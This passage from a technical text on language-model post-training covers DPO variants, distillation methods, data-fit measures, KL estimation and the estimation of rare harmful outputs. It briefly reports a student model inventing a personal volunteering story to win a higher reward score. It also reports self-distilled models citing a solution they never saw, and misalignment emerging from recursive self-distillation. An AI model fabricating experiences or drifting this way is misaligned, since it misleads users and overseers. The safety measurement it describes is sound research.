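Yan and colleagues tested Flex-DPO, which uses a separate $\beta$ for each response. Its loss is the same as DPO-Shift's in different notation, with $f$ equal to the rejected response's $\beta$ divided by the chosen one's. At a ratio of 0.8, the share of full marks on their main mathematics test rose only from 29.9% to 30.1%. On a poetry task, performance peaked near the same ratio and got worse below it.

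A more fundamental change is to replace the KL penalty in the derivation of DPO's loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties built from a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t$ between the student's probability for a response and the reference model's. To resist displacement, the function must have its minimum at $t=1$ or above, though nobody has proved that this condition is sufficient. The KL penalty corresponds to $t\log t$, which has its minimum at about 0.37, so DPO fails the condition. A new loss, SquaredPO, meets the condition, and in tests it reduced displacement while staying competitive with DPO.

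Ren and Sutherland's remedy keeps the DPO loss unchanged but first runs SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins to push them down. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. The method first makes bad responses more likely, which may be unacceptable if they are dangerous and DPO does not fully reverse the change.

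It is unclear how much changing the loss helps in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correcting for multiple comparisons. Such a comparison could still miss a variant that helps mainly when the two responses in a pair are unusually similar.

Developers can also reweight or remove such pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They adjusted the scores for length because the scores otherwise depend on which response is longer. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did on the full data. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training. However, the filter discarded at least 85% of the data,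 and Razin and colleagues did not test whether it improves general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign.

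## What to do when the model rarely produces the wanted response

If one response in 1,000 passes the filter, the developer needs 1,000 samples on average for each response kept. At 400 tokens per response, collecting 10,000 passing responses would take ten million samples, or four billion tokens. Drawing 1,000 samples for a prompt still leaves a 37% chance of keeping nothing, and if the pass rate is zero, more sampling doesn't help. The kept data also get worse, because when only one response in 1,000 is good, a filter that wrongly accepts 1% of bad responses would pass about ten bad ones for every good one.

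Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that GRPO training stalls when the number of samples per prompt times the chance of success is far below 1 on most prompts. With eight samples and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, only 0.8% of groups contain a success, and the rest give no training signal.

The remedies all add something from outside the student: an instruction, a few opening tokens, whole responses or a teacher's token probabilities.

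### Sampling under an instruction

Suppose the student almost always praises the proof that 0.999... is smaller than 1. The developer can add a system prompt such as "Check the user's argument and point out any mistake". If this raises the pass rate to 40%, each kept response takes 2.5 samples on average instead of 1,000. The developer filters the responses as usual, then runs SFT on the ones that passed, paired with the original prompt without the added instruction. Researchers call this prompt distillation or context distillation, because training moves the effect of the prompt into the weights.

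Like the pirate answers described earlier, these data are off-policy but not off-model, because the student wrote them under a different prompt. By the earlier KL formula, their distance from the student has two parts. The first is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the pass rate without the instruction. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 this is 6.9 nats, the minimum for any method whose responses all pass. The second part covers everything else the instruction changed, such as tone, length or references to the instruction itself. A short instruction that asks only for the wanted behaviour should keep this part small. The filter should also reject responses that mention the instruction, for the same reason that honest coding solutions were harmful when they talked about passing tests.

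For problems with checkable answers, the extra text can be a hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) puts part of a reference solution in the prompt and asks the student to write its own solution without copying. Training then uses the original prompt with an importance-sampling correction, which weights each sample by how much more or less likely it is without the hint than with it. This reduces the mismatch between sampling with the hint and training without it, but gives little weight to solutions the student would almost never have found alone.

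### Letting the student finish a better opening

Sometimes no instruction works, but a stronger model can write good responses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, had the stronger model write only the first few tokens and the student write the rest. They measured the quality of the results with a reward model, ArmoRM, and the distribution shift with a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

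The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the student at that position. Dividing by it keeps the weight from falling merely because the student is uncertain. In the earlier four-token example, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, the denominator is 0.458. The ratio is 1.31 for the most likely token and 0.02 for the least likely. A long run of the student's own samples at such positions would have a weight of about 0.86. Wang and colleagues report weights that are usually above 0.9 for on-policy responses and below 0.6 for off-policy ones.

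A short opening written by another model can help because it influences the rest of the response. The reward for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response, partly because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the first two to eight tokens and the student write the rest. They sampled five responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

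| Student | Responses written by | Reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Student | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Student, after Qwen's opening | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Student | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1% | 35.2% |
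| Llama-3-8B | Student, after Qwen's opening | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6% | 37.9% |

For Gemma, an opening of four tokens from Qwen closed three quarters of the gap in reward and hardly changed the consistency weight. Extending the opening beyond ten tokens added little reward, and beyond about 50 tokens the reward fell. The final gains of 2.5 to 4 points may be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and opening length for their own method but took the settings for the on-policy runs from earlier work.

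A borrowed opening can lead the student to invent an answer, which the reward model may score higher than a true one. In one of their examples, the student without help wrote that as a language model it had no personal experiences, which scored 0.08. After a borrowed opening, it wrote a story about volunteering as a tutor "a few years ago", which scored 0.23. A developer who cares about honesty therefore needs a filter that checks for it.

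Wang and colleagues were improving ordinary answers, and a few tokens may not be enough for a difficult proof. For reasoning problems, *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) sets the length of the opening by surprisal, the negative log-probability that the student gives to the reference solution. If the whole solution has a surprisal of 60 nats, a guidance level of one half supplies the beginning of the solution, up to the point where surprisal reaches 30 nats. The method learns which levels let the student succeed while leaving it as much of the surprising part as possible. The opening does not have to come from a stronger model. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), openings from smaller models reduced the number of groups in which all samples failed or all succeeded, but the average reward was lower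 because some openings were misleading.

### Weighting stored pairs

A developer who has only stored pairs can give less weight to those that are far from the student's distribution. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derive the weights from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs of responses from the current student for ever, and keeping a pair only if the stored dataset happens to contain it and so has a label for it. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. Weighting the DPO loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling:

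$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

In theory $w$ is the probability of the whole response, but then a response with a log-probability of −60 would count $e^{180}$ times as much as one at −240, and a handful of pairs would dominate training. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the per-token consistency weight given above, which Wang and colleagues adopted from them. If both responses have a weight of 0.9, the pair counts for 0.81, and if both have 0.6, it counts for 0.36. This favors likely responses much less strongly than the derivation calls for. Training treats the weights as constants, so the student cannot lower its loss by making a pair less likely.

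On UltraFeedback pairs, replacing DPO with WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral-7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are averages over five runs. Dropping the denominator from WPO's weight reduced Mistral's score to 22.0%. However, Llama scored lower on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, after WPO (72.0%) than after DPO (74.7%).

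The method does not always help. Wang and colleagues tried it on pairs drawn from four of the student's own responses and one from Qwen. Gemma-2 scored 72.3% on AlpacaEval 2, above the 68.4% it reached with DPO on its own samples. Llama-3 scored 36.1%, below the 48.1% from the same baseline.

WPO is also poorly suited to teaching a rare behaviour, because it gives a low weight to pairs whose chosen response is unlikely, even when the model could learn the most from them. In an ablation by Zhou and colleagues, weighting pairs only by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting only by the chosen response usually did worse than plain DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, in which the damage comes from pushing down unlikely responses. A developer who wants to teach an unusual response could therefore use the rejected response's weight alone, though Zhou and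 colleagues tested only general instruction following.

### On-policy distillation

If a teacher model can score the student's own text, the developer can use on-policy distillation. Written out, its usual loss is the per-token reverse KL divergence, summed along the student's response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

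Thinking Machines estimate this from the sampled tokens alone. Each token gets the reward $\log\pi_T(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update trains the student on these rewards. A token with probability 0.6 under the student and 0.01 under the teacher gets −4.1, while one with probability 0.3 under the student and 0.6 under the teacher gets +0.7. The teacher only computes probabilities, which is much faster than generating text. The student's samples don't need to be complete.

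In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading phrases received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it followed predictably from the preceding text.

To measure cost, Thinking Machines first ran SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base with 400,000 responses from another model. This brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. They then compared ways of reaching 70%:

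| Further training | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| SFT on more responses, up to 2 million | $1.5\times10^{21}$, plus $3.4\times10^{21}$ to generate them |
| On-policy distillation, 150 steps | $1.7\times10^{20}$, including the teacher |

On-policy distillation needed a ninth of the compute that SFT did if the SFT responses already existed, and about a thirtieth if a teacher still had to write them. The SFT figure is an extrapolation. AIME has only thirty questions, and Robert and Qader (2026) warn in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that two sampling runs of the same model can differ by fifteen points. But Qwen3's developers found a similar advantage over reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation scored 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours, and reinforcement learning scored 67.6% after 17,920.

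In a second experiment, Thinking Machines used distillation to restore lost behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which taught it facts but damaged its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in chat responses written by the original model reduced the damage. They then ran on-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, without the company documents, using the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

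| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| Same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following, and the knowledge score also rose. SFT on the original model's samples might not have done the same. When Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with its own unfiltered samples, instruction following declined at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts and its stored samples become off-policy. A fixed teacher corrects this drift because it scores the student's current outputs.

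#### When the student never writes the right token

The restored behaviour was already common before distillation. For a rare response, reverse KL has a serious weakness. Suppose that at some position the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The gradients on the right token's logit are

$$\text{forward KL: }\ \pi_\theta(v)-\pi_T(v)=-0.989\qquad \text{reverse KL: }\ \pi_\theta(v)\left[\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)\right]=-0.011$$

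Both raise the logit, but the push from reverse KL is 86 times weaker and goes to zero as the student's probability does.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested whether a student could learn new facts and new skills from a teacher. The facts were random tables that map pairs of digits to a digit, so a student could only know an entry by having learned it. One teacher knew tables that the student did not, and another could combine familiar tables in branching calculations that the student could not do. Averaged over four models, reverse-KL distillation brought students to 79% on new branching structures but only 13% on the unfamiliar tables.

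Changing to forward KL raised the score on unfamiliar tables from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. These scores were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text. The pattern held for real questions about events in 2026, where the teacher answered 85% correctly but its student went from 11% to 10% after reverse-KL distillation.

The teacher also needs to offer something the student hasn't already learned. In *AuXSpec* (2026), distilling a 27-billion-parameter teacher into a 9-billion-parameter student did not help, apparently because both had been trained with SFT on the same data. But a teacher doesn't have to be good in every respect. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew trained one teacher with SFT and another with reinforcement learning to fix bugs with as few edits as possible. On new kinds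 of bugs, the SFT teacher changed far more code than necessary, but the students of both teachers made similarly small edits.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy distillation from SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose pretraining was designed for safety. The on-policy student was more robust to attacks and kept most of its general ability. The off-policy student could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety training.

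### Self-distillation

A developer without a stronger model can use the student as its own teacher by giving the teacher copy extra context $c$, such as a document, a worked example or an error message:

$$\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})$$

The student answers the prompt without $c$. The teacher copy, which is given $c$, then predicts the token at each position of that answer, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Some versions keep the teacher fixed, while others set its weights to a moving average of the student's.

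This works only if the extra context improves the model's responses. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on choosing the right call to a software tool. The model succeeded on 42% of requests without a demonstration and on 100% with a suitable one in its context. The model with the demonstration was also about half as far from the original model as one trained on the demonstrations with SFT (0.68 nats against 1.26).

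Prompt distillation trains the student on text the teacher writes, while self-distillation trains it on text it writes itself, though both can use the same teacher and loss. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on learning facts from recent Wikipedia articles. With the teacher's text, the student needed about a fifth as many training tokens to reach 78% accuracy, but its final accuracy was lower than with its own text. When a student doesn't know the facts, its text soon drifts into generic prose, where the article has little effect on the teacher's predictions. On a chemistry task, the training signal in the first quarter of a response was 3.3 times that in the last quarter.

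To solve this, they let the student write until the two distributions differ by more than a set threshold, then have the teacher choose the next token. On three tasks, this nearly matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the fully on-policy method with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. The design is promising for rare responses because the teacher can supply a token that the student would never have chosen. This method and the best version of Shenfeld and colleagues' method both used forward KL, which may be why they could teach new facts when Tang and Yang's reverse-KL runs could not.

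The evidence is much weaker for reasoning. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two prominent methods. One of them, SDPO, shows the teacher a successful attempt and any error messages. Large gains had been reported for it in coding, but the training and test sets contained the same problems. They separated the two sets and trained three models for 200 steps. On new problems, SDPO lowered the models' accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points.

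The other method, OPSD, gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. This training raised Qwen3-8B's average on three competitions from 63.1% to 65.0%. The solution was not responsible for the improvement, since the average was 65.1% when the teacher received the solution to a different problem and 65.3% when it received none. Gains were much larger when the student had to answer without its long reasoning mode, because it learned to imitate a teacher that had the mode switched on.

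Self-distilled models can also come to rely on context they no longer have. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) describes students that referred to a "reference solution" nobody had shown them. This became more common throughout training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. One explanation, which *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) attributes to earlier work, is that each problem has its own solution, so a student without it can learn only an average of the teachers' predictions. A student can learn the contents of a fixed text, so self-distillation seems better suited to a document or a written policy, such as the safety policy in *PolicyAlign* (2026), than to solutions of individual problems. Repeated self-distillation needs separate safety tests, because *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*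 (2026) reports that rounds that look harmless can still lead to misalignment.

### Choosing a method

The developer should first estimate the pass rate on the prompts that matter, with and without a few candidate instructions. If 300 samples contain no pass, the true rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The 5% threshold in the table is a rule of thumb. At that rate, each kept response takes 20 samples on average.

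| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| At least 5% of samples pass | Ordinary filtering |
| Fewer pass, but an instruction raises the rate | Prompt distillation |
| The missing behaviour depends on a fixed document or policy | Self-distillation with forward KL |
| A stronger model is available only as a source of text | Its openings, with the student writing the rest |
| A teacher's token probabilities are available, and the student sometimes succeeds | On-policy distillation with reverse KL |
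| The same, but the student almost never succeeds | Forward KL, or SFT on the teacher's responses first |
| Only stored pairs are available | DPO weighted by the rejected response |

Comparing token probabilities is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary, which often means choosing a teacher from the same model family. With any method, the developer can measure the pass rate again after a short run. Once it reaches a few percent under the ordinary prompt, filtering the student's own samples becomes practical, and the remaining rounds can use them. The same reasoning applies to recipes that start with off-policy pairs and then switch to on-policy ones.

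## Measuring the difference between the two methods

A developer can measure how well a dataset fits a student model before training the student on it. The student processes each prompt with its stored response and assigns a probability to every token, which takes one pass through the model and no sampling. The same measurement on the student's own samples for the same prompts gives a baseline.

### Scoring the data

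The simplest score is the mean log-probability per token. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the same number on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A student's perplexity would be 1 if it predicted every token with certainty, and 4 if it gave four tokens equal probability at every step.

An average log-probability can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose 95 tokens in a 100-token response have a log-probability of −0.2 and the other five have −6. The mean is −0.49 and the perplexity is 1.63, the same as for a response whose tokens all have a log-probability of −0.49. But the five unlikely tokens, to each of which the student assigns a probability of only 0.25%, account for 30 of the 49 nats of SFT loss, or 61%, compared with 5% for any five tokens in the uniform response. The SFT gradient on the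 logit of each unlikely token is also about 5.5 times as large as for each of the other 95 tokens. It therefore helps to report the share of the loss that comes from the least likely 5% of tokens alongside the perplexity.

For preference pairs, the developer should measure the model's probability for the chosen and rejected responses separately, because squeezing is worst when the rejected response is very unlikely. It is also worth measuring how easily a simple classifier can tell the two apart.

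A poor response can have a low perplexity. For example, one that repeats the same sentence twenty times has a perplexity close to 1. Fit is more useful for choosing among responses that have already passed a check. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) showed this in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* with a method called GRAPE. They took about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic problems, collected solutions from six models, and removed solutions with wrong answers. For each problem, they kept the solutions with the highest probability under the base model, then trained on them with ordinary SFT. The table gives average scores on coding and mathematics tests.

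| Base model | Original dataset | Solutions from Llama-3.1-405B only | Random solutions, three times as many | Likeliest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Training on the most likely solutions gave better results than training on the strongest model's solutions in every comparison. Qwen's gain over the original dataset may be overstated, because two of its nine scores with that dataset are identical to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which looks like a copying error. For anyone repeating the method, log-probability per token is a better measure than whole-sequence probability, which favours short responses. These results do not show whether perplexity also predicts which abilities a student loses.

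### Correcting for uncertainty

Perplexity mixes up two things. A token can have a low probability because the author writes differently from the student, or because many continuations are reasonable at that point, as in the first line of a story. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, separate the two with the centred log-likelihood, which adds the entropy of the student's distribution at that position:

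$$\varphi_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of a token sampled from the student, so the student's own samples score zero on average, however uncertain the student is. In the four-token example, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.93 nats and the tokens score +0.42, −0.27, −1.48 and −3.67. The consistency weight in WPO makes a similar correction but has no fixed baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that, among scores that add some function of the distribution to the log-probability, adding the entropy gives the best signal-to-noise ratio for separating the student's text from other text.

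Small mismatches are detectable because the scores add up over a response. If every position were like the one above, the total for 200 of the student's own tokens would have a standard deviation of about 9.6. The paper's error bound then implies that the student's own text has at most about a 0.4% chance of scoring below −40, an average of only −0.2 nats per token.

The paper also states that text from another distribution $q$ scores minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the student on average. That holds exactly only if $q$ and the student have the same entropy. The general formula is

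$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\varphi_t]=-D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)+H(\pi)-H(q)$$

An author who always chose the first of the four tokens would score +0.42, even though the divergence is 0.51 nats. So a dataset that another model generated at a low temperature can seem to fit the student better than the student's own samples do. A positive average is better read as a warning of low variety than as evidence of an especially good fit.

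In experiments with several models, most tokens in stored responses scored much like tokens in the student's own responses. A few outliers, often conjunctions and transitional words, accounted for the difference. This supports reporting the share of loss that comes from unlikely tokens. Judging fit by eye is unreliable. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed a model the right answer and asked it to write a solution in its own style, the results looked like the model's normal writing but still scored like text from another source.

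### Following log-probabilities during training

Likelihood displacement does not show up in the DPO loss, so the developer should record the absolute log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses at regular intervals, for both training and held-out pairs.

If the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response falls by 10 nats, the exact text becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the typical token's probability drops by only 5%. The student may just be wording the same answer differently. Tang and colleagues found that the stored chosen responses became less likely in all their runs, including the online runs that produced the better students, though the fall was clearest in the offline runs. A developer who sees a fall can therefore investigate further by sampling new responses to see what has gained probability, and by tracking the most likely token at each position, as Ren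 and Sutherland did to detect squeezing.

### Estimating KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far training has moved the student overall. The version in the RLHF objective averages over the trained student's outputs, so the developer has to sample from the trained student, without changing the temperature or truncating, and score each sample under both the trained student and the original model. Averaging the log-ratio over stored chosen responses gives a different quantity, which can be negative no matter how far the student has moved.

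*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several estimators. The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ over the samples. It is right on average but noisy. In the four-token example, pushing token 4 down changed the probabilities to 0.683, 0.253, 0.062 and 0.002, a KL divergence of 0.019 nats from the original distribution. The estimate from a single sampled token is +0.13 for token 1 and −0.17, −0.38 or −1.46 for the others, so it is negative almost a third of the time.

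A popular fix from John Schulman adds $\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1$ to each term. This correction averages zero and makes every estimate non-negative. But it becomes very large when a sampled response was much more likely under the reference model. At a log-ratio of −10, it adds about 22,000.

The Rao–Blackwellized estimator avoids both problems. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these up:

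$$\hat D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\big)$$

In the four-token example this gives 0.019 every time. Some noise remains over a whole response because the sampled text still varies. Both models compute these distributions anyway, so this adds little computation.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the plain and Rao–Blackwellized estimators both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. The plain estimator would need about twice as many samples to match the precision of the Rao–Blackwellized one. Schulman's version gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The samples that caused this large deviation were mostly negative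 reviews, which had been likely before training.

### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence weights each output by how often the trained student produces it. If training raises the probability of a harmful sequence from one in a billion to one in a million, the sequence becomes a thousand times more likely, but its term in the sum is only $10^{-6}\times\log 1000$, or about 7 millionths of a nat. A developer would need a million samples on average to see it once.

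A rare behaviour can change a lot even when the total KL divergence is low. If training changes nothing else, a behaviour can rise from one in a billion to about 0.7% of responses with a divergence of only 0.1 nats. The divergence can also stay low when a behaviour disappears. If a student stops giving a kind of answer it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs, would be infinite in this case. The measured divergence also depends on the prompts, so a small value on chat prompts is no evidence that it is small on code prompts.

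### Measuring rare outputs

If the developer already has the exact text of a harmful answer, they can directly compute the probability that the student assigns to it. This works at any probability, even $e^{-240}$, and makes it easy to compare checkpoints. But the probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that show it, so training could make one harmful text much less likely while making a reworded version more likely.

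In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave instructions for making dangerous substances. In most experiments, they scored one fixed answer per substance because scoring is fast. They acknowledge that this leaves out equally useful answers with the same words in a different order. They also tried scoring a single key word after the start of the answer, and sampling responses to check whether the key word appeared anywhere. Sampling came closest to measuring the behaviour they cared about, but took the most compute.

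#### Sampling and the rule of three

If a behaviour has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples contain no example of it is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. Setting this to 5% gives $np=\log 20$, which is almost exactly 3. So if a developer sees no examples in $n$ samples, the rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For example, if none of 1,000 samples contains a harmful answer, the rate is below 0.3% at that confidence level. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million samples with no examples.

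Comparing two students takes more evidence. If one student gives no harmful answers, the other must give at least six in the same number of samples for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With only five, all of them would come from the same student by chance in 1 of 16 cases, which is more than 5%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much an evaluation can miss when it checks only one response per prompt. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and a judge model scored the responses.

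| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama seemed safer than Qwen at first, but Qwen seemed safer after 1,000 samples per request. The figures in the last column are very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if there were none. Olmo's low figure implies that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers, but the rate could be higher for other models.

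#### Sampling where the behaviour is common

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a modified model, called the proposal, that misbehaves more often. Each harmful sample then counts in proportion to how likely it was under the student compared with the proposal:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here $q$ is the proposal, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If half the proposal's responses are harmful, and the student is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the estimate is 1 in 20,000.

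Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adding a direction to the student's internal activations that makes it refuse less. They switched back to the original student after the first few tokens, so the ratios for the remaining tokens were exactly 1 and added no noise. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimate can be far too low if the proposal rarely produces the kinds of harmful answer the student would give. When comparing two trained students, the developer should therefore check each student's proposal against plain sampling on prompts where harmful answers are common enough to count.

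The estimated probability of a harmful answer changed by several orders of magnitude when another model reworded the requests without trying to attack the student. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimate was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. The result of a comparison that uses one wording per request may therefore depend mostly on which wordings happened to be chosen.

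Two later methods address the choice of proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the student to produce the rare event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events below one in ten million in the most easily checked setting, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from GPT-2, however, the 95th-percentile error was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Such estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a student has become twice as safe.

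In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the student. They pause generation at several points, group the partial responses by how likely each seems to lead to the event, and give each group a similar number of continuations. Suppose two of 100 partial responses look dangerous. The algorithm copies them until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and thins the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. The weights still sum to one, and the estimate is right on average however the developer forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. The developer can also reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes, which importance sampling may not allow.

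#### Extrapolating to prompts nobody has tested

The methods above estimate risk for a given prompt, but a deployed student will meet far more prompts than any test contains. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of the behaviour for each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest values to larger sets of prompts. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that $-\log Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor.

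For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-5}$. The exponent has shrunk to 5/6 of its previous size. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of $10^{-4.17}$ for one prompt in 10,000, and applying it once more gives $10^{-3.47}$, or about 1 in 3,000, for one in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, their forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. It seems better suited to deciding whether a student needs more safety work than to ranking two students with similar results.

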